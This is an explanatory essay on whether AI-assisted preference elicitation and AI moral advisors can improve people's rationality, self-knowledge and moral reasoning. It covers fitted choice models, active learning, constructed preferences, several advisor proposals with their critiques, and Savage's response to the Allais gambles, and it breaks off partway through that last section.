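# Can AI-assisted preference elicitation improve people's rationality and moral reasoning?

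## What preference elicitation is and what improvement would mean

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions, or observing their choices, to build a model of what they want or value. Usually the model is meant for someone else, such as a retailer who wants to recommend products or an engineer who wants a household robot to carry coffee the way its owner likes. But answering the questions and then seeing the resulting model could also make the person more rational or better at introspection or moral judgment.

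Suppose Ana is looking for a flat and cares about two features, daylight and a short commute. A program shows her pairs of flats, and from each pair she picks the one she would rather rent. From her answers, the program computes an attribute weight for each feature, a number for how much it counts in her choices. The weights that best account for her answers are called the fitted model, and showing them to her is called model feedback. Ana said at the start that daylight and commute mattered equally to her, but her fitted model gives daylight three times the weight of the commute.

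### From choices to weights

The program needs a rule that connects weights to choices. The usual one is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum of weight × difference))

Each flat has a score between 0 and 1 on each feature, higher being better, and "difference" means A's score minus B's. Suppose flat A scores 0.8 for light and 0.3 for commute, and flat B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The differences are then 0.4 for light and −0.6 for commute. With the fitted weights (3, 1), the weighted sum is 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the formula gives a chance of about 65% that Ana takes A. With the equal weights she claims, say (2, 2), the sum is 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4, and the chance falls to about 40%. The two sets of weights therefore give different predictions about which flat she will probably rent.

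The ratio of the weights represents what she cares about, and their overall size reflects how reliably she acts on it. Weights of (6, 2) keep the three-to-one ratio but raise the chance of choosing A from 65% to 77%.

To fit the model, the program looks for the weights that make Ana's actual answers most probable. A single answer is weak evidence about the weights, because Ana could give it whether its probability was 65% or 40%. With more answers, the method can work well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a user study in which about 40 pairwise questions were enough to learn accurate weighted-sum models of what people want from a system for allocating donor hearts. The researchers also collected people's explanations in their own words and gave them to language models, but none of the language-model methods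 predicted the remaining answers better than the weighted sum.

### Picking the next question

Forty questions is a lot to ask of anyone, so many programs choose each question based on the answers so far, which computer scientists call active learning. They commonly pick the question with the highest expected information gain. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that a good question is one where the overall prediction is uncertain but each candidate hypothesis alone gives a confident prediction. Any answer is then evidence against at least one of the hypotheses.

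Suppose the program has narrowed Ana's weights down to two hypotheses, (3, 1) and (2, 2), and assigns each a probability of 50%. It can compare three possible questions. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Pair offered (light, commute) | Chance she takes the first flat if (3, 1) | Chance if (2, 2) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
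| (0.8, 0.3) or (0.4, 0.9) | 65% | 40% | 0.04 bits |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 88% | 50% | 0.13 bits |
| (0.9, 0.9) or (0.2, 0.2) | 94% | 94% | 0 bits |

If one flat is brighter and also has a shorter commute, the choice gives the program no information, because Ana would pick that flat under either hypothesis. A choice between a very bright flat with a terrible commute and a very dark one with an excellent commute gives about three times as much information as the original pair. If Ana picks the bright flat, the probability of (3, 1) rises from 50% to 64%, and the program repeats the calculation for the next pair.

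Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this criterion to teach robot arms how to carry things near people and stoves. Before each question, they add a short message that names the features the robot is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them. In their user study, the messages significantly improved the robot's estimates of people's preference weights. This clearly benefits the robot, but the benefit to Ana is less clear, because a message telling her to look at the daylight may change which flat she picks.

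Active learning also relies on assumptions that may fail for moral questions in particular. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists three: the person's preferences stay the same during questioning, the program fits the right kind of model, and the answers contain little noise. The paper then tests simulated people who violate each assumption. When the violations were mild, active learning still did better than asking random questions. When simulated preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen later questions based on answers that no longer held.

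### Three things that could improve

Introspective accuracy is how closely a person's account of what drove their choices matches what the choices show. Ana said "equally", but her choices imply three to one. Psychologists measure accuracy by making this comparison across many people. But Ana may just repeat the fitted weights after seeing them, so a fair test needs fresh choices. The fitted model may also be wrong. If the bright flats in the sample were mostly on high floors and the program had no feature for height, it would attribute Ana's liking for a view to daylight, and her own account could be more accurate.

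Rationality here has two parts. The first is coherence, meaning that a person's preferences agree with one another. If Ana prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, she would pay a little for each swap and could end up with the flat she started with, having paid every time. Theories of rational choice rule out such cycles with choice axioms, which are general rules that preferences should obey. The second part is that choices should serve the person's aims. Coherent preferences may not do this. For example, someone who always rents the flat whose street comes first in the alphabet is coherent. If Ana mainly wants the move to give her more evenings with her daughter, bright flats an hour from work are poor choices, however consistently she makes them.

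Moral judgment is the hardest of the three to score because people don't agree on the correct answers. Ana can at least say a year after the move whether she is happy in the flat, but there is no similar check on a decision about which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as coherence, stability (giving the same answer when asked again) or endorsement (approving, after reflection, of a change in one's own views), although a bigot can score well on all of them.

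Moral philosophers have a standard procedure for the situation, called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, following John Rawls, describes it as adjusting both general principles and judgments about cases until they agree. Suppose Ana's landlord believes that owners may let to whomever they like, but also that turning away a tenant for her religion is wrong. To resolve the conflict, he narrows the principle to say that owners may refuse tenants only for reasons that bear on the tenancy. The new principle also applies to his habit of refusing families with children, which he had thought harmless. He must either give up the habit or find a reason for it that bears on the tenancy.

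A narrow equilibrium only makes a person's existing views consistent. Rawls favoured a wide one, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theory from outside ethics. He wanted the starting judgments to come from people who are reasonably informed, are not frightened or upset, and stand to gain nothing from the answer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can meet all these conditions and still be confidently and grossly wrong. Reflective equilibrium therefore describes careful moral thinking, but reaching it is only weak evidence that a person's conclusions are right.

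*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that a person and an AI system carry out this process together. The system would represent principles as explicit rules or measures, and judgments as a set of decisions people accept. It would also point out possible moral blind spots, but the person would make the final decision. The paper presents this as a design and works through an example about fairness in negotiation.

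### How elicitation might produce an improvement

People overlook things that matter to them, and a question can bring those things to mind. The best evidence comes from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), which asked business students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives and ticked those that applied to them. In the 62 usable responses, students had listed an average of 6.0 of their relevant objectives unaided and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the master list. Some of the ticks probably reflect politeness, but politeness is a less likely explanation for the rankings: 71% of the students had missed at least one of the objectives they ranked in their own top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. A question can help with either of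 the causes of these omissions that *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) identifies: people don't think broadly enough across the range of objectives, or deeply enough within it.

Putting a view into words can also make it more definite. Ana may have only a vague liking for "light" until someone asks whether she means morning sun in the kitchen or a desk where she can read without a lamp. Choosing seems to have a similar effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people who chose between options then valued the one they picked more and the one they rejected less. They report that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. This finding is also a reason for caution, because a preference can become firmer without becoming wiser.

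Model feedback affects how people see themselves. Ana thinks she weighs light and commute equally, but the program infers that she gives light three times as much weight. She may simply accept that description, or she may accept it but dislike it and decide to give the commute more weight from now on. Numbers are a clumsy way to discuss preferences, and some researchers are replacing them with sentences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in plain language and editing them in that form. Its method prompts a language model for short, general reasons why people might favour one item over another, such as a taste for irreverent humour.

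Finally, a person who sees two of their own answers conflict may revise one of them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. A person can see that one of these answers must change without having a theory of rationality. Choice axioms may work in the same way. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports a suggestion by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the axioms can act as compelling reasons for a decision once someone points out that they apply. On this view, a person could repeatedly violate an axiom and still agree with it when shown the violation.

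### Does elicitation uncover preferences or help make them?

All of this depends on whether people have a preference before they are asked about it. Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the third umpire's view, which implies that people form preferences in the process of being asked for them.

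His main evidence is the preference reversal. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

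The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They used real incentives and tried to rule out thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers about the same bets. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the amounts of money at stake. The effect also appears outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, only 4% of their answers implied that choice.

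Ana's three-to-one ratio may therefore partly reflect being asked to choose. If the program had asked how much extra rent she would pay for each feature, it might have fitted different weights, and there would be no obvious way to tell which set was hers.

Plott later named the rival view the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people behave inconsistently in unfamiliar tasks but find out what they stably prefer with enough practice. *Preference Discovery* compares this to trying a new food, since someone who has never eaten celeriac has to taste it to know whether she likes it. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, though in several experiments people's choices moved closer to the standards of rational choice as they gained experience.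 Slovic himself reports that preference reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those experiments do not settle the matter, because harsh penalties could either uncover a stable preference or just train people to give consistent answers.

According to *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, people will never learn some of their tastes through experience, because trying one thing means forgoing another, and they are least likely to learn their tastes for things that are rare or expensive. Renting a flat is both, and few people do it often enough to learn by trial, so questions about imaginary flats may be the only practice Ana gets.

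There are positions in between. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on constructed preferences went too far and that lasting dispositions drive many choices. *Values and preferences* argues that the answer depends on what "constructed" means, since all preferences are constructed if the word means only that context affects them. Most likely, people have some settled preferences and construct others, and the mix varies with the subject. Ana probably has a settled dislike of long train journeys but no settled view of how many extra minutes on a train an hour of sun is worth.

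Where Ana already has a stable preference, the fitted model can be right or wrong about it, and she improves by coming to see it correctly. Where the questioning helps to make the preference, there was no earlier fact for her to be accurate about, so improvement has to be judged by the quality of the process. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew that conclusion for surveys that ask people to put a price on nature. They wanted survey designers to work as architects building a defensible statement of value, whereas others had seen themselves as archaeologists digging one up. Helping to build a preference carries an added responsibility. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's point that a doctor whose explanation of a treatment helps to form the patient's preference should know this and take care not to dominate.

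Because elicitation can construct preferences, improvement is also harder to measure. Suppose a program tells Ana that she cares most about light when choosing a flat. She believes it and starts choosing brighter flats, and a month later her self-description matches her choices almost perfectly. Her measured introspective accuracy has risen, although the program may have been wrong about her in the first place. A study can guard against this by also comparing her new self-description with choices she made before the feedback, or by giving some people a false model of their preferences to see whether they shift towards it.

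### What a ranking leaves out

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to model. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another, but not why. Values such as honesty or beauty are thick concepts because they describe a thing as well as praising it. People construct their preferences from such values and the reasons that go with them. Suppose Ana and her neighbour both have weights of (3, 1), Ana because she paints and her neighbour because dark winters depress him. If each is offered a flat with steady northern light and no direct sun, Ana may love it and her neighbour may not, but the fitted model makes the same prediction for both.

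They also object that using a single score assumes a person can always trade one value off against another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. The logistic model can't represent this difference, because it gives a probability near 50% both here and for a choice between two equally good flats. Yet taking twenty euros off the rent of one flat would settle the choice between flats, while a similarly small improvement to one country wouldn't help someone torn between freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead modelling decisions in three steps: evaluate the options separately under each value, combine the evaluations where the person is able to, and then decide, leaving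 some pairs unranked.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so somebody has to select a few, and that selecting them takes a theory of what values are and how they are structured. Ana's program asked about light and commute because a designer had chosen those as the features of a flat to compare. If she cares most about living near her sister, the questions won't reveal that, however well the program selects them.

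The heart-transplant result is evidence against part of this critique. In a narrow domain with a sensible list of features, weights alone predicted people's answers as well as methods that also used their explanations. A hospital or a robot needs such predictions, but someone trying to understand herself, or to reason better about a moral question, also needs the reasons so that she can examine them and find flaws. A ratio of "three to one" alone could surprise Ana, but she has to know what the light is for to decide whether she ought to change it.

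## AI moral advisors: what their proposers claim and what critics answer

An AI moral advisor helps a person decide what they ought to do, or get better at deciding. Most designs rely on preference elicitation, because the system first has to find out what the user values. Proposers hope these systems will improve users' moral judgment as well as their self-knowledge. None of the five main proposals came with a trial showing that users improve, so the case for them rests on argument. Researchers have, however, run experiments with chatbots that perform some of an advisor's tasks.

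### Five proposals

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed a system that would apply a person's own principles more consistently than the person can. The proposal builds on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and always consistent. The advisor would share these traits, but its verdicts would depend on principles that the user enters. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains that the advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", within limits that moral experts set in advance, such as a ban on recommending theft. Suppose Ana enters altruism as her main principle, and the advisor tells her to give away most of her disposable income. If she refuses, she has reason to ask whether she is as committed to altruism as she thought. Giubilini and Savulescu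 expect such moments to bring users closer to reflective equilibrium, in which their principles fit their judgments about particular cases.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this leaves the user too passive, since she only has to accept or refuse the advice. They also reject handing moral decisions over to machines completely, because people disagree about which moral theory to build in, and because a society that obeyed such a machine would lose the dissent that moral progress needs. Their assistant would ask the user for her judgment and her reasons, and would mostly reply with questions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, list its five jobs: supplying relevant facts, clarifying vague concepts, pointing out contradictions, detecting biases, and suggesting how to carry out a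 decision. The assistant might ask Ana what she means by "fair", whether she has any further reason, or whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. She makes the final judgment herself, and is supposed to improve by practising.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends this design by arguing that nobody becomes more moral by losing autonomy. Autonomy here requires people to endorse their values after thinking about them and to have the resolve to act on them. Subtle nudges towards good behaviour don't meet this standard if they bypass a person's reasoning. The assistant should therefore be neutral about which values are right and assess only how the user reasons. Lara thinks that, with some precautions in its design, it could teach reasoning better than a human instructor using the same method.

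Both designs depend on what people can report about themselves. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose adding outside evidence. Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, is a language model further trained on one person's diaries, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. It could also draw on calendars or financial records. It would describe which values someone with this record seems to put first, and predict what such a person would do now. It would also show its confidence level and the factors behind its answer, so that the user could dispute it.

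They imagine a user called Alex who cares about family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE would detect that she is visiting her parents less often, and suggest video calls before her next trips. The proposers call this a "moral mirror" because it compares her self-image with an outside view of her.

*Design Sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a coach for what Forethought calls reflection scaffolding. The coach would build a psychological map of the user from conversations, journals and voice notes, and help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. It would mostly let her talk, then ask a question, repeat something she said or challenge a claim that seems wrong. She and the coach would then agree on small experiments and later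 check-ins. The aim is to help her make decisions she will still endorse afterwards. Forethought notes that many people already use ordinary chatbots for something like this.

CONSIDER is a working prototype for topics such as abortion, immigration and war. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
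2. A language model asks for her core belief, her reasons and how strongly she holds it, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. A second model writes a profile of someone who disagrees, with that person's values, main claims and non-negotiable commitments.
4. A third model argues with her from that profile and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or about values.
5. Further models analyse the conversation, including where the two sides agreed and how willing she was to admit uncertainty.

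The profile stays fixed during the argument because a language model might otherwise drift towards agreeing with her or just contradict whatever she says. The rationale for presenting an opposing view comes from John Stuart Mill. The view may be right or partly right, and even if it is wrong, answering it helps people understand why they believe what they do.

### The argument they share

These designs differ in how much they tell the user, but most of the case for them rests on four premises:

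1. People hold values that they fail to apply.
2. A system can identify those values.
3. Showing people their values, or the conflicts among them, prompts them to revise their judgments or conduct.
4. The revised judgments are better.

CONSIDER fits the pattern least well. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that earlier advisors treat moral error as a problem inside one person, whereas many disputes are between people whose views are coherent but incompatible. Their tool still relies on the second premise, because it has to describe the user's position before opposing it. On the fourth premise, they aim for a clearer understanding of the disagreement and don't count agreement or moderation as success.

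### Values that people fail to apply

People sometimes fall short of their own standards. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) gives the example of Flora, who is choosing lunch in a restaurant. She may conclude that she ought to be vegetarian and still order the roast beef because it smells good. Or she may choose the beef to protect the climate, wrongly believing that it has a smaller carbon footprint than the imported salmon. A system with information about her aims and the relevant facts could help her avoid either mistake.

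Liu and colleagues doubt that people have one stable set of values that they could fail to live up to. They cite evidence that moral judgments shift with framing, recent experience, and details such as whether a harm involved physical contact. They also think some apparent inconsistency is useful. People attend closely to who caused a harm and how bad it was when they assign blame, but more to motives when they give praise. Many people believe praise and blame should mirror each other, and an advisor could hold them to that belief. But blame mainly serves to punish and praise to build relationships, so making them symmetrical might damage both.

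iSAGE is partly a response to this objection, since it would track values as they change. But this makes it harder to say when someone has failed to live by her values. Giubilini and colleagues describe Alex's year in two ways: her conduct is diverging from her family values, and family has become a less dominant value for her than career. Both descriptions fit the same calendar. If her conduct shows what she values, she hasn't failed to apply anything, and if her values are what she professes, the travel is a lapse. The system can show her that the visits have become rarer, but only Alex can decide which of these it means.

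### Identifying the values

Giubilini and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred users' preferences from short descriptions of them, with more than 80% accuracy when the models' stated confidence was high. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether such abilities could provide self-knowledge or moral guidance. Predicting a choice is also easier than finding the value behind it. Ana and her neighbour, for example, both want bright flats but for different reasons. The records may also mislead, because people write social media posts for an audience, and whatever a person never writes down or does online will be missing.

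O'Neill and colleagues add that no advisor can be fully personal, because designers decide which questions it asks, which options it shows first and how it describes them, and users can't inspect most of these decisions. O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that a user could confirm that the system was serving her values rather than someone else's. Someone who builds one for political or commercial ends would have an incentive to exploit this. The system would also hold unusually sensitive data, which employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and governments might want to see.

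Users can, to some extent, check a system's description of their values. The business students recognised many objectives that they had failed to list, which shows that recognising a value can be easier than coming up with it. CONSIDER relies on this when it asks the user to confirm its summary. But people may accept a description because it is fluent and flattering. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that people who use a system repeatedly will adopt its vocabulary for their own beliefs, a risk they call belief offloading.

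### Whether seeing leads to revising

Liu and colleagues argue that the people who most need correction will resist it. Motivated cognition is the tendency to accept information that suits one's worldview and attack information that doesn't. It appears in judgments about climate change, Brexit and many other subjects, and better-educated people are no less prone to it. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern when AI systems made the recommendations. They predict that users will follow advice they already like and reject the rest, which would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An advisor that learned from its users' reactions could make this worse by offering more of the advice they accept.

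They also point out that deciding whether to take moral advice is itself a moral judgment, so it is open to the same biases the advisor was meant to correct. Jean-Paul Sartre makes a related point with his story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If the young man asks a priest for advice, he chooses the priest knowing roughly what that priest will say. Someone who can choose among several AI advisors, or set the principles of one, can also do so knowing roughly what advice they will get.

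This objection is strongest against a system that issues verdicts. Giubilini and colleagues reply, in effect, that a description can be useful even to a user who rejects it, because she first has to consider whether it fits her. That seems plausible for a mild surprise, such as learning that she visits her parents less often than she thought, but less plausible for beliefs tied to her identity. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that arguing against such beliefs may entrench them, and that some users will treat the conversation as a debate to win. Forethought adds that people with fixed beliefs may gain the most from reflection but are among the least likely to start using a tool for it.

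Even people who revise may not change in the direction the designers hoped. Giubilini and colleagues discuss a committed environmentalist who learns from iSAGE that he has not lived up to his standards. He might fly less, or he might get discouraged and give up on the cause. They say users can restore the fit between ideals and actions by changing either one. A study that measured only this fit would score both responses as improvements.

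### When a person's coherent values are bad

Suppose a landlord sincerely believes that people from outside his town deserve no consideration. He rents only to locals and would accept the same treatment elsewhere. An advisor that applied his principles would help him exclude outsiders more reliably. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish value alignment, which means bringing judgments and decisions into line with the user's core values, from moral improvement, which means making those judgments and decisions better. If the core values are badly wrong, more alignment can make the person morally worse. Landes and colleagues conclude that advisors built on the user's own values work only for people whose values are already right.

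Giubilini and Savulescu answer that moral experts should set limits that no user can override. But Liu and colleagues show that such limits are hard to write. A rule against racial discrimination might forbid advising someone to favour minority-owned shops, and a rule against all violence might forbid tackling an armed attacker. Adding exceptions would help, but someone has to choose them. The more the experts decide, the less the advice depends on the user's own principles, which were supposed to protect her autonomy.

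Socratic questioning can help the landlord somewhat without imposing values on him. If he believes that outsiders pay late, the assistant can ask for his evidence, and many bad moral views rest on false beliefs of this kind. It can also ask what he would want if he had to move. But if he has checked the facts and accepts all the implications of his view, a neutral assistant has no further way to test his reasoning. CONSIDER would go further by presenting the strongest case for treating outsiders as equals, which introduces the rival principles that a wide reflective equilibrium requires. He could still reject that case after hearing it.

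People's conduct can also be better than their principles. Imagine a man who believes in obeying every law and knows that his neighbour is illegally hiding a refugee family. He keeps meaning to report them but can't bring himself to do it. A moral mirror would show him a gap between his values and his behaviour, and if he closed it by reporting them, the family would suffer. His reluctance may respond to something important that his principle leaves out. A good advisor would therefore have to treat a gap as a reason to examine the principle as well as the behaviour.

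The most modest defence of the fourth premise is that it holds on average. Forethought accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think the world goes better when people generally decide well by their own standards. This is a claim about how most people's considered values compare with their actual choices. It could be true, and if so, it would justify offering such tools widely even though the tools would make some users worse. It wouldn't show that a particular user's more coherent judgment was also a better one.

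### Deference and the loss of moral skill

Critics also worry that relying on AI advice could cause moral deskilling, the gradual loss of the ability to judge and act well through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues compare it with satellite navigation, which gets drivers to the right place but leaves them worse at finding their own way. They argue that if the system were switched off, a person who had only followed its advice would be no better than she was before using it, and might be worse.

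Their remedy depends on a distinction between two ways of learning from someone. Suppose Rahij notices it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who believes him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window so she sees for herself. An authority machine works in the first way, giving moral advice for the user to accept. An inspiration machine works in the second way, directing the user's attention to something and leaving her to work out what follows.

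The difference matters because a person who understands why something is right can apply the reason to new cases. O'Neill and colleagues describe Flora visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked a chicken. Suppose the right thing is to eat it, and Flora does so only because her advisor recommends it. If she hasn't grasped that refusing would slight her grandmother's effort, she will be no better able to decide what to do on the next visit. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that her action may have less moral worth, because she didn't act on the reasons that made it right.

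Another advantage of inspiration, according to Landes and colleagues, is that its source need not be reliable. If a colleague jokes that Sonja botched her statistics, and she checks and finds a real mistake, it doesn't matter that he knew nothing about it. Likewise, a user who tests a language model's argument doesn't have to trust the model. But testing arguments protects her only against bad ones that she can recognise. If she keeps seeing some considerations in the model's arguments and never sees others, her conclusions may be lopsided as a whole even if each one is well reasoned.

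It is also hard to design a system that prompts reflection without telling users what to do. A user may take the question "are you sure you want the steak?" as an invitation to think or as an order. Landes and colleagues admit that the system must seem worth listening to without seeming like an authority, and that people usually want assistants to make choices easier. They classify iSAGE as an inspiration machine because its purpose is to prompt reflection. But Alex could easily treat a prediction of what someone with her values would do as authoritative, since it is drawn from years of her own records.

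Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motivation to do what is right, but most of their case for inspiration concerns understanding, which leaves a gap in their argument. Flora may understand why she should skip the beef and still order it, and more questions about the reasons won't necessarily change that.

Some deference may be justified despite its drawbacks. O'Neill and colleagues accept that people may sometimes rely on another person's moral advice, for instance when little is at stake or when they can't resolve a hard question and expect someone else to do better. They are less sure that this extends to a machine, which nobody can hold responsible for bad advice. Liu and colleagues note that the advisor is least controversial for utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences. In Flora's case, her grandmother probably cares more about whether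 Flora eats the chicken than about how she decided.

The worries about resistance and deskilling can both be right, because people can ignore an advisor at some times and depend on it at others. If users defer when the advice suits them and resist when it doesn't, they will both lose practice at moral thinking and keep their biases. A test of any advisor should therefore examine separately how users respond to welcome and unwelcome advice.

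### Choices that a person's values do not settle

All five proposals assume that more insight into one's values helps with deciding. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks where that help would end even under ideal conditions, with a rational user and an AI system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. The paper judges each option by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest total. In what Villiger calls easy choices, the person could in principle work this out alone, but AI can find options faster, estimate probabilities more accurately, and ask questions that help the person see how much an outcome matters to them.

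Villiger treats hard choices differently, following the philosopher Ruth Chang. She holds that two options can be "on a par": neither is better, but they are not equally good either, because they offer different kinds of value. For example, someone might choose between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents pursuing truth. Since the existing reasons don't settle the choice, the person can drift into one career or commit to it. Committing means creating a new reason by an act of will, such as deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being.

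An AI system can help with this in a limited way. Talking to it may lead the person to think of such a reason, or she may find one in its text and adopt it. One objection is that the machine then makes her decision for her. Villiger agrees that this would happen if she asked a chatbot which career to choose and obeyed. But if she recognises a consideration as one she wants to live by, it becomes her own reason, even if the AI supplied the words.

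Parity also causes trouble for elicitation. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone who commits to tennis. He will keep choosing tennis, just as he would if he had always preferred it, and a program that fits weights to his choices can't distinguish the two cases. If it then reports that he values tennis more, it presents a decision he could have made differently as a discovery. This hardly matters for a choice of sport, but parity is most common in major decisions such as careers. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the options differ in the kind of value they offer and the data fit several explanations equally well.

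Villiger's most negative conclusion is about transformative choices, a concept from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Suppose Ana's neighbour is deciding whether to have a child. According to Paul, he can't know what being a parent is like for him until he is one, so he can't assign it a value. Becoming a parent may also change the preferences on which he based the decision.

AI might seem able to fill the gap with evidence from other parents. The difficulty is that utilities, the numbers that represent value in decision theory, have no natural zero or unit. Ana might rate parenthood at 80, but to translate this onto her neighbour's scale, a system would need a conversion such as:

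neighbour's value = a × Ana's value + b

With two unknowns, it would need two outcomes whose values it could match across both scales, and Villiger thinks no such outcomes exist. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect. But people may understand the words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value.

Training a system on the neighbour's own emails and browsing history doesn't solve the problem. The system might learn that he watches a lot of baby videos, but to predict from this whether he would enjoy parenthood, it needs a general rule drawn from other parents' experience, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. A rule drawn only from his own past, such as that he usually enjoys what he writes about warmly, is based on his experience of things other than parenthood.

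This argument may set too high a standard. Villiger accepts approximate beliefs in ordinary decisions, and suggests that someone who has never had an allergic reaction to shellfish could use other people's descriptions to judge how bad it would be. If testimony is good enough there, it should also count for something in deciding whether to become a parent, even if it is much less precise. Evidence from thousands of parents who resembled the neighbour before they had children seems relevant to his decision, even though he couldn't learn from it what his own life would be like.

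The problem of changing values is harder to answer. Suppose a system accurately predicted that the neighbour would be glad to have become a father and would stop caring about the travel and late nights he now loves. He would still have to decide how much weight to give his present preferences against the ones he would acquire. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and better predictions won't settle the question because it is about how much each set of preferences ought to count.

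## People shown that their choices break rules they accept

The case for AI moral advisors assumes that people revise a judgment when they see that it conflicts with another. Economists have tested a version of this assumption with choices between gambles, where the rules are exact and anyone can prove a conflict.

The most famous subject was Leonard Savage, an American statistician who had worked out a set of axioms for rational choice. He presented them at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between imaginary gambles, and his answers broke one of the axioms (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

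### The Allais gambles

Savage later published the gambles with prizes in dollars:

| Choice | Option | Chances and prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| First | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

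Savage picked Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. In the first choice, even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing seems too great to take for a chance at a bigger fortune. In the second, a 10% chance of winning and an 11% chance feel about equal, so the gamble with the bigger prize is more appealing.

To see what is wrong with this pair of answers, imagine a lottery with 100 tickets that gives exactly the same chances:

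| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is one of the last 89, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Those tickets therefore give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. Without the last column, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so someone who takes Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 should also take Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

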